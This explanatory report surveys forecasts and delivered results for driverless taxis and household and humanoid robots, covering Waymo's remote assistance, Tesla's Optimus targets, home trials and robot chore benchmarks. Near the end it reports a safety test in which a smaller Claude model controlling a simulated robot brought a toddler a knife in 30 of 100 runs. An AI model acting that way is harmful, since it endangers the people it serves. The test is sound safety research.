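The comparisons also don't cover freeways or snowy cities. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a sober person paying attention. The studies support the narrower claim that Waymo's cars crash much less than the average driver on the city streets where Waymo has chosen to operate.

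### How operators made the problem smaller

Forecasts in the 2010s often described a car that could go anywhere. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 by solving an easier problem. Each simplification allowed an earlier launch but postponed some of the work.

Geography was the most important factor. Waymo maps an area in detail and tests there before it carries passengers, so its cars never have to handle an unfamiliar street. This let it open in the Phoenix suburbs years before it could have served the whole country, and without a Level 5 car, which it still does not have. But each new city took further work. After Phoenix, Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

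Leaving out freeways removed another large part of the problem. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, where speeds are highest. Leaving them out also meant that riders waited five years for freeway rides.

Weather limits work differently because an operator can apply them day by day. In May 2026 Waymo stopped service in Atlanta while it changed how its cars handle flooded roads (Reuters, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*, 2026). It also paused service in Dallas and Houston during severe weather (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026). A company that can pause in heavy rain can open before its cars can handle flooding, but customers can't rely on the service enough to give up their own cars.

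Remote assistance probably saved the most time. When a Waymo car encounters a situation it cannot interpret, it can request advice from a person in an operations centre. Engineers then do not have to prepare it for every unusual situation in advance, because it only has to detect that it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

When driverless cars rely on staff for help, too many requests can arrive at once, as happened during a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes intersections blocked by stationary Waymos. The company paused the service and later changed the software so that cars would proceed more decisively during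 outages.

The other weakness is that a car requests help only when its software detects a problem. Remote staff can do little if the software fails to recognise a construction zone and the car drives into it at speed.

### How one crash stopped Cruise

California suspended Cruise's permits after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that month. A human driver caused the first impact, but the robotaxi then dragged a pedestrian for tens of feet, probably making the injuries worse. Brooks adds that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about the incident.

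Cruise's setback came mainly from one severe crash, badly handled, and had little to do with its average safety record. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, and judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to turn those counts into rates, so outsiders could not tell whether its cars were safer than human drivers. Uber's programme had a similar setback after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

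A company that expects a single disastrous crash to close it down needs a much lower failure rate than that of human drivers. Suppose it plans to drive 100 million miles. To have a 90% chance of surviving, it needs fewer than one such crash per 950 million miles, about a tenth of the rate at which human driving kills people. A cautious company would therefore expand slowly even if its cars were already better than the average driver.

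A fleet can keep operating after a serious incident. In 2026, federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo kept operating through that inquiry and through the recall over construction zones, its sixth. Even California's ban in November covers only freeways. The severity of the harm seems to matter a great deal, and the regulator's trust in the company may too.

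### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

Brooks argues that Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised. "Self-driving" originally meant a car with no driver on board and nobody elsewhere giving it control inputs. Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents whom riders can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who earn around $20 for going out to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

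Waymo replies that its remote staff give the car information while the car does the driving. It says it designed the system this way from the start, and that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice. A teleoperator who steers the car is its driver, and a slow connection could cause a crash, whereas someone who gives information to a stationary car is doing something closer to a dispatcher's job.

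Federal crash data cannot settle the matter, because the reporting form has an entry for remote operators but does not separate people who steer from people who advise. Cruise used that entry, while Waymo writes "none" even though it also uses remote assistance. Jang found that a search for crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. The search returns no Cruise crashes, although Cruise also ran driverless cars.

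Even Brooks now accepts services with remote help for the prediction about 50 cities, because he says the meaning of the term has changed. He still does not count a car with a safety driver in either front seat. That seems the right standard for most forecasts, because passengers and investors were promised a taxi without a paid driver in it. Musk's forecast of "complete autonomy" is harder to excuse on this basis.

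How often the cars need help matters more for cost than for the definition, and Brooks expects it to decide whether robotaxis make money. Waymo publishes no rate. The best public figure comes from Cruise, whose chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. The company put this at roughly one session every four or five miles. At that rate, one person could in principle assist 25 to 50 cars, but only if no two cars needed help at the same time.

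## When were household and humanoid robots expected, and what has been delivered?

Forecasts of household robots are older than forecasts of robotaxis, and the results have fallen further short. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, although it came late and covers few cities. Tens of millions of homes have a floor-cleaning robot, but most forecasters had a general-purpose helper in mind. In late 2026, the closest product to that on sale to the public was a $20,000 machine that depended heavily on a remote operator.

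### A robot in every home

Joseph Engelberger's company Unimation put the first industrial robot to work in a General Motors plant in 1961. He later turned to robots that would work among people, and his 1989 book *Robotics in Service* argued for machines that would do housework and help old people stay in their own homes. His next company sold a much narrower product, HelpMate, a wheeled cabinet that carried meals, medicines and records along hospital corridors.

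*The New York Times* reported in April 2006 that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication wanted a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. The manager of the ministry's robot project had a personal goal of 2010. The official target is one of the few in this field with a range. At the end of 2020, most South Korean homes didn't have even a robot vacuum, so the target was too early if read as a forecast. But ministries set targets partly to encourage companies to act, and nobody said how likely this one was to be met.

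Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, made the phrase "a robot in every home" famous with his 2007 Scientific American article, *A Robot in Every Home*. He compared robotics with the early personal computer industry and could imagine robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". He gave no date, so the forecast can't be late. He also expected few of the robots to look like people and most to do one job each, which has held up well. The article's illustration shows a home PC connected to robots that clean floors, mow the lawn, fold laundry, dispense food and medicine, and keep watch. Floor cleaners and mowers now sell in large numbers and fixed cameras do most of the watching, but the laundry-folding robot has yet to be delivered.

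Gates put the South Korean target at 2013 and cited a Japan Robot Association forecast that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. The market research firm IDC put 2024 sales of robot vacuums, by far the most successful household robot, at about $9 billion. Other personal robots would add to that, but probably not the more than $40 billion needed to reach the forecast.

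*Innovation 25*, a strategy that Japan's cabinet adopted in 2007, described a day in the life of an invented family with a household robot in 2025. Ordinary homes still had no such robots when that year ended. The family was only an illustration, so the strategy is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the Robot Association's figure, which was presumably calculated.

### What households bought instead

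iRobot launched the Roomba robot vacuum in 2002 for about $200. Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. IDC counted more than 20 million robot vacuums shipped by all makers in 2024.

A robot vacuum avoids most of what makes housework hard for a machine. It moves on wheels over a flat surface, never has to pick anything up, and can clean a missed corner the next day. Two companies that tried to automate laundry could not avoid these difficulties.

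In 2015, the Tokyo company Seven Dreamers Laboratories showed its Laundroid, a large cabinet with cameras and robot arms meant to take clothes from a drawer, fold them and sort them by owner. It was meant to cost about $16,000. It needed five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt, so 30 garments would have taken two and a half to five hours. At the CES trade show in 2018, it failed to fold a BBC reporter's black T-shirt, which staff said its cameras could not recognise. The company went bankrupt in April 2019 with debts of about $20 million.

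FoldiMate, a rival machine, cost much less because its owner had to clip on each garment by hand. That left the owner with the hardest part of folding laundry, which is finding one shirt in a heap and working out which way up it is. Laundroid attempted this step but did it slowly and unreliably. FoldiMate's maker advertised a price of $980, a load folded in about five minutes and first deliveries in late 2019. The machine could not handle socks or sheets. It never reached customers, and the company closed around 2021.

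### Tesla's targets for Optimus

The newer forecasts are mostly about humanoids, robots with two arms and usually two legs. Humanoid makers argue that a machine shaped like a person can use tools, stairs and kitchens built for people.

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, later named Optimus, in August 2021 and promised a prototype for the following year. Tesla showed one on time but missed most of the later dates. Fortune (2022), Morris (2024), Longport and Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) report the main ones.

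| When | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Shown in September 2022 |
| August 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | Not on sale by December 2026 |
| September 2022 | Ready to take orders in three to five years | Open until September 2027 |
| April 2024 | Working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024; deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Some basic tasks; no deliveries |
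| July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" robots inside Tesla in 2025; hopefully high production for other companies in 2026 | Neither |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things | Hundreds built; no material use |
| 2025 | 50,000 built in 2026 | No figure published; early production had only begun by October |
| January 2026 | Start of production before the end of 2026 | Early production under way by October |
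| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

Estimates of Optimus output in 2025 come from outside Tesla. Verdict cites a report in *The Information* that output was in the hundreds, and New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* (2026) puts it below 500, or less than 5% of the January target. Musk had halved that target by March 2025. According to Longport, he then reportedly gave up the target because of problems with the robot's hands.

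The amount of work the robots did fell even further short of forecasts than the number built. In January 2025 Musk said he was "confident" that several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. Twelve months later he told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and was there mainly to learn. If "confident" meant a 90% probability, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

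New Market Pitch counts 11 promises Tesla made about its Optimus robot and finds only one kept, the prototype. That tally is too harsh, because five of the promises, including a claim that the robot would fetch groceries, had no deadline and so can't be overdue. Of the six with deadlines, Tesla missed five, and these are largely versions of a single forecast that Optimus would soon be useful and on sale.

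Musk's only forecast with a range is also his only early one that could still come true. In Reuters' *Tesla's robot waves but can't walk, yet* (2022), he expected Tesla to be ready to take orders in three to five years, or between September 2025 and September 2027. He also guessed that the robot would cost less than $20,000 and spoke of developing it over a decade or more. As of December 2026, the forecast for orders is still within its range. If Tesla opens orders only when it starts delivering to other companies, around the end of 2027, the forecast will have missed by about three months. It was far better than any forecast Musk made about Optimus in 2024 or early 2025, when he was closer to the product and should have known more.

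The wait for outside customers has hardly shortened. In April 2024, the first promised delivery was eight to 20 months away. In October 2026, promised delivery was still about 14 months away.

Musk has become more careful as production has approached. In January 2026 he warned that early production would be slow (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, 2026). In April he refused to give a production target for the year. He told investors that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and that the slowest of them would determine the pace of production (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026).

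Tesla has since begun early production in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes a second line, in Texas, for ten million. Musk said in October that the Fremont line would need at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said the AI, the hands, and durability still needed work, since the robot must not wear out after a month. Fingers are especially difficult because they have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant use.

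Tesla has published no production, order or sales figures for Optimus, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). On 6 December Musk repeated the late 2027 date for building Optimus at scale, again without saying how many robots he expected (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

If Tesla publishes a figure for robots built, even a total of 20,000 might not include any that have done paid work. Tesla collects driving data from customers' cars but has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

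### Figure, 1X and the person behind the robot

Figure, a Californian start-up, has had the most ambitious plans for home robots among Tesla's American rivals. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that it would begin "alpha" tests in homes that year, two years earlier than planned. A few trials in employees' houses would meet that target, so outsiders can barely judge whether Figure met it. Figure's best-documented work is at BMW's car plant in South Carolina. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Electrek described an active BMW pilot in April 2026.

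1X, a Norwegian-American company, has gone furthest in selling to households. It opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025 and promised deliveries to American homes in 2026. Buyers pay a $200 deposit, then either $20,000 or $499 a month. By July 2026, deliveries were expected at the end of the year, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. As of early December, that deadline had not yet passed.

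When *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before its launch, a person wearing a headset controlled it in every task. Mielnik reports that operators will also control the delivered robots remotely at first, which has raised doubts about privacy. In late October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes 1X's new water-resistant hands for NEO, which can sense touch, but adds that the robot needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

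This takes much more human labor than Waymo's remote assistance, because a teleoperator can operate only one robot at a time. If an operator cost $15 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 33 hours of help, with nothing left for the robot. 1X can therefore keep its promise for 2026 with teleoperated robots, but it probably can't make money from them at that price unless NEO soon does most of the work alone.

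1X tells its customers about the operators, but viewers of robot videos usually have to guess whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers in October 2026 for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos had one, all of them from Figure. One was partly labelled, five gave no information, and one from 1X had no captions to check. An unlabelled robot may still be autonomous, and a label is only the maker's claim, but a forecaster who treats such videos as evidence of autonomy will tend to expect household robots too soon.

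Tesla's public events have added to the confusion about how much its Optimus robots do on their own. People remotely operated some of the robots at an October 2024 event, according to a *Bloomberg* report cited by New Market Pitch. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Many viewers thought it was copying an operator taking off a headset.

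### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

Factories, mostly Chinese, already produce thousands of humanoids. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 of them by AgiBot and about 4,200 by Unitree, both Chinese companies. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, puts the number installed that year at about 20,000. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports his view that the number actually working is in the low thousands and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

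Shipments have since grown quickly. Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that China will ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. If China made nearly all of the 13,000 to 20,000 machines in 2025, it would ship roughly 40,000 to 60,000 in 2026. Fang expects about half the demand to come from factories, 30% from government and private programmes, and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations.

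Fang's breakdown sounds much more industrial than Zhou's. The mix may have changed between 2025 and 2026. Fang and Zhou are also counting different things, since a factory's purchase of a humanoid to test whether it can do a job counts towards factory demand, even though the factory gets little useful work from the robot. Zhou's estimate is more relevant to forecasts of useful robots, though it is one executive's impression and not a survey.

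The factory jobs that do exist are narrow. Nexithon Technologies cites Aitu's sewing robots, which separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, or about one failure in every 33 attempts. PIABOT ran its G2 robot on seat-belt parts for eight hours. The robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time per task from 18 seconds to 12.9. That is impressive, but eight hours is a short test. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless miles shows, with 95% confidence, only that the robot fails less than once in about 760 tasks. At 12.9 seconds per task, failures could still occur as often as about every two hours and 45 minutes.

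American companies have far fewer robots but somewhat better records of what the robots do. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, has the longest commercial history. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic crates used in warehouses, at the logistics company GXO's site in Georgia. The work began in 2024 and Agility announced that total in November 2025, so Digit averaged roughly 150 to 300 totes a day, depending on the start date. GXO gave the same figure in October 2026, so the current total is unknown. Agility lists three robots at the site, but neither company has published how many robots moved the totes or how many hours they took.

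Agility had nine committed customer sites in October 2026, most with only a handful of robots. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362. One robot earns about $100,000 a year in its illustrative model for investors, so that revenue is about what three or four robots would earn in six months. Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, but the order is from a single customer with ties to the company and depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones.

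These robots do paid work for customers, so humanoids have been deployed under a loose definition, but not yet on a scale that would meet most forecasts. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. He has little reason to play them down, because GXO has agreed to expand its work with Agility to two more sites and may take up to 1,000 robots from another maker, Apptronik.

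### What optimists and sceptics expect next

Rodney Brooks is the most useful sceptic to compare with the manufacturers because he puts dates on his predictions. He is not neutral, though, because his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses and factories.

| | Optimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial work | Musk: Optimus delivered to other companies around the end of 2027. Agility: up to 25 customer sites by the end of 2027 | Kelleher: no return on GXO's humanoids until about 2028 |
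| Hands | Musk: remaining problems solved around the end of 2027 | Brooks: dexterous hands generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 |
| Homes | 1X: NEO in American homes by the end of 2026 | Brooks: a robot that can get around almost any American home on sale no earlier than 2030, and affordable no earlier than 2035 |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. Agility could reach 25 sites before GXO earns a return, because customers often pay for trials that lose money. NEO could arrive in December 2026 and work in a few tidy houses without settling Brooks's prediction, which is about a robot that copes with stairs, clutter and narrow gaps in almost any home. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated this, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear floors.

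Brooks also predicted in 2018 that, before 2028, no robot would be able to physically help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He now thinks that prediction is safe, because he has not seen a robot demonstrate even one of these tasks dependably. Engelberger was promoting robots for this purpose in 1989.

Brooks's newer predictions are harder to test. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoids will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he gives no measurement for "pathetic". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe to be close to people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems, so he could attribute any safe walking humanoid to such an invention.

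The clearest disagreement is about hands. Brooks predicts that dexterous robot hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040, so they could arrive earlier or later than he expects. If factories can buy them in 2028, soon after Musk expects Tesla to have solved its remaining problems, they will have arrived before Brooks's range. A working hand on Tesla's own robot would not be enough to prove him wrong, because it would not be generally available.

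## How well do robots do housework now?

By late 2026, robots could do parts of most household chores, but floor cleaning and laundry folding were the only ones that any company had shown them doing reliably in unfamiliar homes.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the state of the art that February for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each task, they placed the best robot of any shape that worked without human control at one of five stages. At the early research stage, robots have done only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means most of the required skills work reasonably reliably in controlled conditions. Pilot deployment is real use in a limited area or role, and production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value.

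| Chore | Grade, February 2026 | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, made a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad, learning new recipes |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Carried a can to a plant and poured | Accuracy; they spilled water and wet the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters | One robot that does the whole job |
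| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building | Lifting the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded new garments in a new home | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in new homes | Success on the first try |

None of the six had reached a pilot. Warehouse picking was already in production, and roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated its reliability at above 99%. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves to suit the robot, but a household robot has to cope with new pans and moved furniture.

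Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places. Companies had rarely shown it except in folding and tidying. They were less worried about speed, because although robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, a slow robot still saves its owner time if the owner is out. Some robots are getting faster. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a company demonstration, two humanoids tidied a bedroom in under two minutes.

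### Results since February

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new model, Helix 2.5. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels in homes they had never entered, with objects that were not in their training data for those chores. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

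Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in unfamiliar homes (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). They made the bed 67% of the time but tidied the toys only 40% of the time (Hart, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, 2026). Figure ran the test itself, though with blind grading. Its previous model had about the same success rate in a single place where Figure had already collected data, so unfamiliar homes are only part of the difficulty.

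Progress in cooking has been slower. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot called SeeLight S1 that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. Reheating food is much easier than Rivière and Denain's cooking task, which includes chopping and peeling. But using a microwave is still an advance, because in February robots had hardly used any kitchen appliance other than a dishwasher.

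Laundry folding is probably now at the pilot stage. The American start-up Sunday put its Memo robot in 20 homes in autumn 2026, and it folded clothes without remote control for 99.8% of the working time, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). The case for general cleaning is weaker. Gatsby, a San Francisco company, has charged $150 for a humanoid to clean an apartment since May, but Hart reports that autonomy remains a problem.

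### How a robot learns a chore

Most of the robots in Rivière and Denain's survey run on foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data before anyone trains them for a particular job. Engineers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images what a teapot is and that people fill it with water. They then train it on recordings of many physical tasks to produce a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

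The last step is fine-tuning on one chore. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the model learns from those demonstrations. The model has already learned basic geometry and what a teapot is from earlier training, so it doesn't have to learn them from the demonstrations.

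Several companies and laboratories have measured how much the earlier training helps by giving the same fine-tuning to models with and without it. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds foundation models for robots, did this in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports similar tests on robot arms, and Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports them for laundry.

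| Test | Success without pretraining on physical tasks | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, folding in familiar settings | 96% | 100% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling*, short familiar tasks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling*, long tasks in a harder, unfamiliar setting | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Figure, three chores in unfamiliar homes | 9% | 56% |
| Sunday, folding in unfamiliar settings | 14% | 100% |
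| Physical Intelligence, a set of difficult everyday tasks | 0% | 52% |

Pretraining added 4 to 15 percentage points in familiar settings and 35 to 86 in unfamiliar ones. A robot that has seen only one kitchen can learn movements that work only there, while one that has learned from many places is more likely to learn what they have in common. The companies benefit from showing that their data is valuable, but the pattern holds in every test that separates familiar from unfamiliar settings.

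Pretrained robots still need to be taught each chore. Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on tidying, bed-making and towel folding in other places, so its test measured transfer to new homes, not new chores. Reliability is also a problem. Holson warns that a robot that succeeds in a video might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He says each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

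That data is expensive because it isn't readily available on the internet. The robotics company Generalist has recorded more than half a million hours of manual work by people wearing pincers that capture small movements, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores, and receives about 55 minutes of recordings every second, according to Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026). At that rate, Figure would match Generalist's collection in less than a week.

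General-purpose models may also reduce the need for specialized robot training. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

### The Robot Olympics

Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. He chose them to be easy for people and just beyond what robots could do.

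Physical Intelligence attempted them that December with a version of its π0.6 model. It won gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key, and cleaning a greasy pan with a sponge and water. It won silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog mess with a bag. The robot also made a peanut butter sandwich and cleaned a window.

Hardware limits kept the robot from winning the two missing golds. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which was against the rules. *Scientific American* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as completed, apparently including the orange.

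Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the sock task needed about eight. The average success rate was 52%, and the robot completed 72% of a task on average. Physical Intelligence says it did not try to make the robot as reliable as possible, but a householder would not accept a robot that fails to make a sandwich half the time.

The tests also showed that the robot's skills transferred little to unfamiliar situations. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks.

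Robots progressed faster than Holson forecast. He expected them to complete a few bronze tasks in the first month or two, most of the rest over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed most of the tasks in about three months. Holson has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He did not cut it further because a product has to work far more often than a demonstration, and he points to the long wait between Waymo's first road tests and the first ride he could buy.

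His next set of challenges, from January 2026, includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* notes that he labelled two of the new tasks, taking out the trash and frying an egg, "long horizon", although neither takes a person more than five minutes.

### Tests that robot companies did not design

Success rates are lower on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. Models learn from 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks, and researchers then test them on 50 tasks, including 16 multi-step tasks not in the training set. *CheckVLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 36.1%, the highest among the systems it compares. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, an older model related to the one in the Robot Olympics, scored about 17%.

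*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a widely quoted finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This does not contradict Figure's 56%, because Figure tested three chores for which it had prepared its robots. The broad tests are more relevant to a buyer who wants a general helper, though a robot may do better or worse in a real kitchen than in a simulation.

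Independent tests on real robots are rare because someone has to own the hardware and put everything back in place after each attempt. RoboArena, a community project, spreads the work by having volunteers compare pairs of models. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered but often failed to complete their assigned evaluations.

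### How small error rates ruin long chores

Suppose a chore has $n$ steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the whole job. The chance of finishing is $p^n$. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at each step would finish a 50-step chore only about 60% of the time:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

Now suppose the robot can notice and undo a share $r$ of its failures, and tries the step once more when it does. Its success rate per step rises to

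$$p + (1-p)\,r\,p$$

| Success per step | 50-step chore, no recovery | Robot retries 80% of failures | Robot retries every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 24.2% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 54.7% | 88.2% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.0% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that is right 95% of the time and always notices its mistakes would finish far more chores than one that is right 99% of the time but never notices them. Teaching robots to recover from mistakes may therefore make them useful for housework sooner than perfecting each movement would.

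By the same arithmetic, a 40% success rate in Figure's 14-toy test implies that the robot handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time. To tidy the whole room nine times in ten, it would need to handle each toy correctly about 99.2% of the time, cutting failures from about one toy in 16 to one in 130. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster, with some rooms going well and others badly.

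Success rates for even single steps are often well below 99%. *SLA* (2026) tested a model 150 times on each of 24 short tasks in simulated kitchens. The model closed a drawer in 97.3% of trials but moved an object from a cabinet to the counter in 21.3%.

Robots sometimes fail at chores because they choose the wrong place for an object, a problem that better hands would not fix. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) tested π0.5 on a simulated chore with two pickups and two placements. The model picked up the first object in 92% of runs and put it down in 80%, but put it in the correct place in only 38%. After the second placement, 12% of runs were still successful. Each time, more than half of the remaining runs failed at choosing the correct place, while far fewer failed at picking up or putting down.

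Planning is also difficult. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems plan long household jobs from ordinary instructions. The best system met 59% of the goals but completed only 16% of the tasks in full.

Evidence that recovery helps is promising but limited. CheckVLA adds a model that checks during the task whether the robot's actions are working. It ranked first on multi-step tasks that it had seen in training, but its overall lead over the next-best system was only 0.2 percentage points, and the two systems differ in other ways. The AI company Anthropic has tested general-purpose models as supervisors of a robot's movements. The robot did worse overall with a supervisor than without one, but the strongest supervisors helped with tasks that it could not do alone.

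Retrying also can't fix some mistakes. A robot can pick up a dropped shirt, but it can't undo a burned meal or a broken glass. Other mistakes are dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot, in situations designed to provoke failures, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A household robot needs a very low rate of errors like that, even if it is good at retrying.

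### Do robot hands need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks argues that robot hands without rich touch sensing will not become dexterous by learning from video. A video shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press, and people rely on feeling that pressure to hold an egg or find a key in a pocket.

Holson, who works at Brooks's company, Robust AI, used to expect something similar. He thought a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensors. Cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, let them judge force from how things bend, such as the knife flexing and the bread giving way as they spread peanut butter. Holson says this works far better than he expected, and that touch sensors are still expensive, delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

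These results refute a strong version of the argument, that robots without touch cannot do delicate household tasks, but they leave Brooks's own claim largely untested. Physical Intelligence's robots learned mainly from people teleoperating robots, so the training data included the robot's own movements. The robots also have simple grippers, which can do a surprising number of chores but lack the dexterity of a human hand.

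Figure's September test is more relevant to Brooks's doubts, because its robots had learned from recordings of people. Success rose sixfold, but the robots were handling toys, towels and bedding, which rough handling doesn't damage. RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026) describes touch feedback as a requirement for a finer task, dispensing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. That is a reporter's judgement, and nobody at RoboHorizon tested the syringe task with cameras alone.

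A better test would be a job in which the robot's hand blocks the view of what it is doing. One example from Rivière and Denain's industrial tasks is connecting cables inside a cramped computer case. As of February, no robot had attempted the whole task. Holson said that nobody knows yet how a robot could find keys in a pocket.

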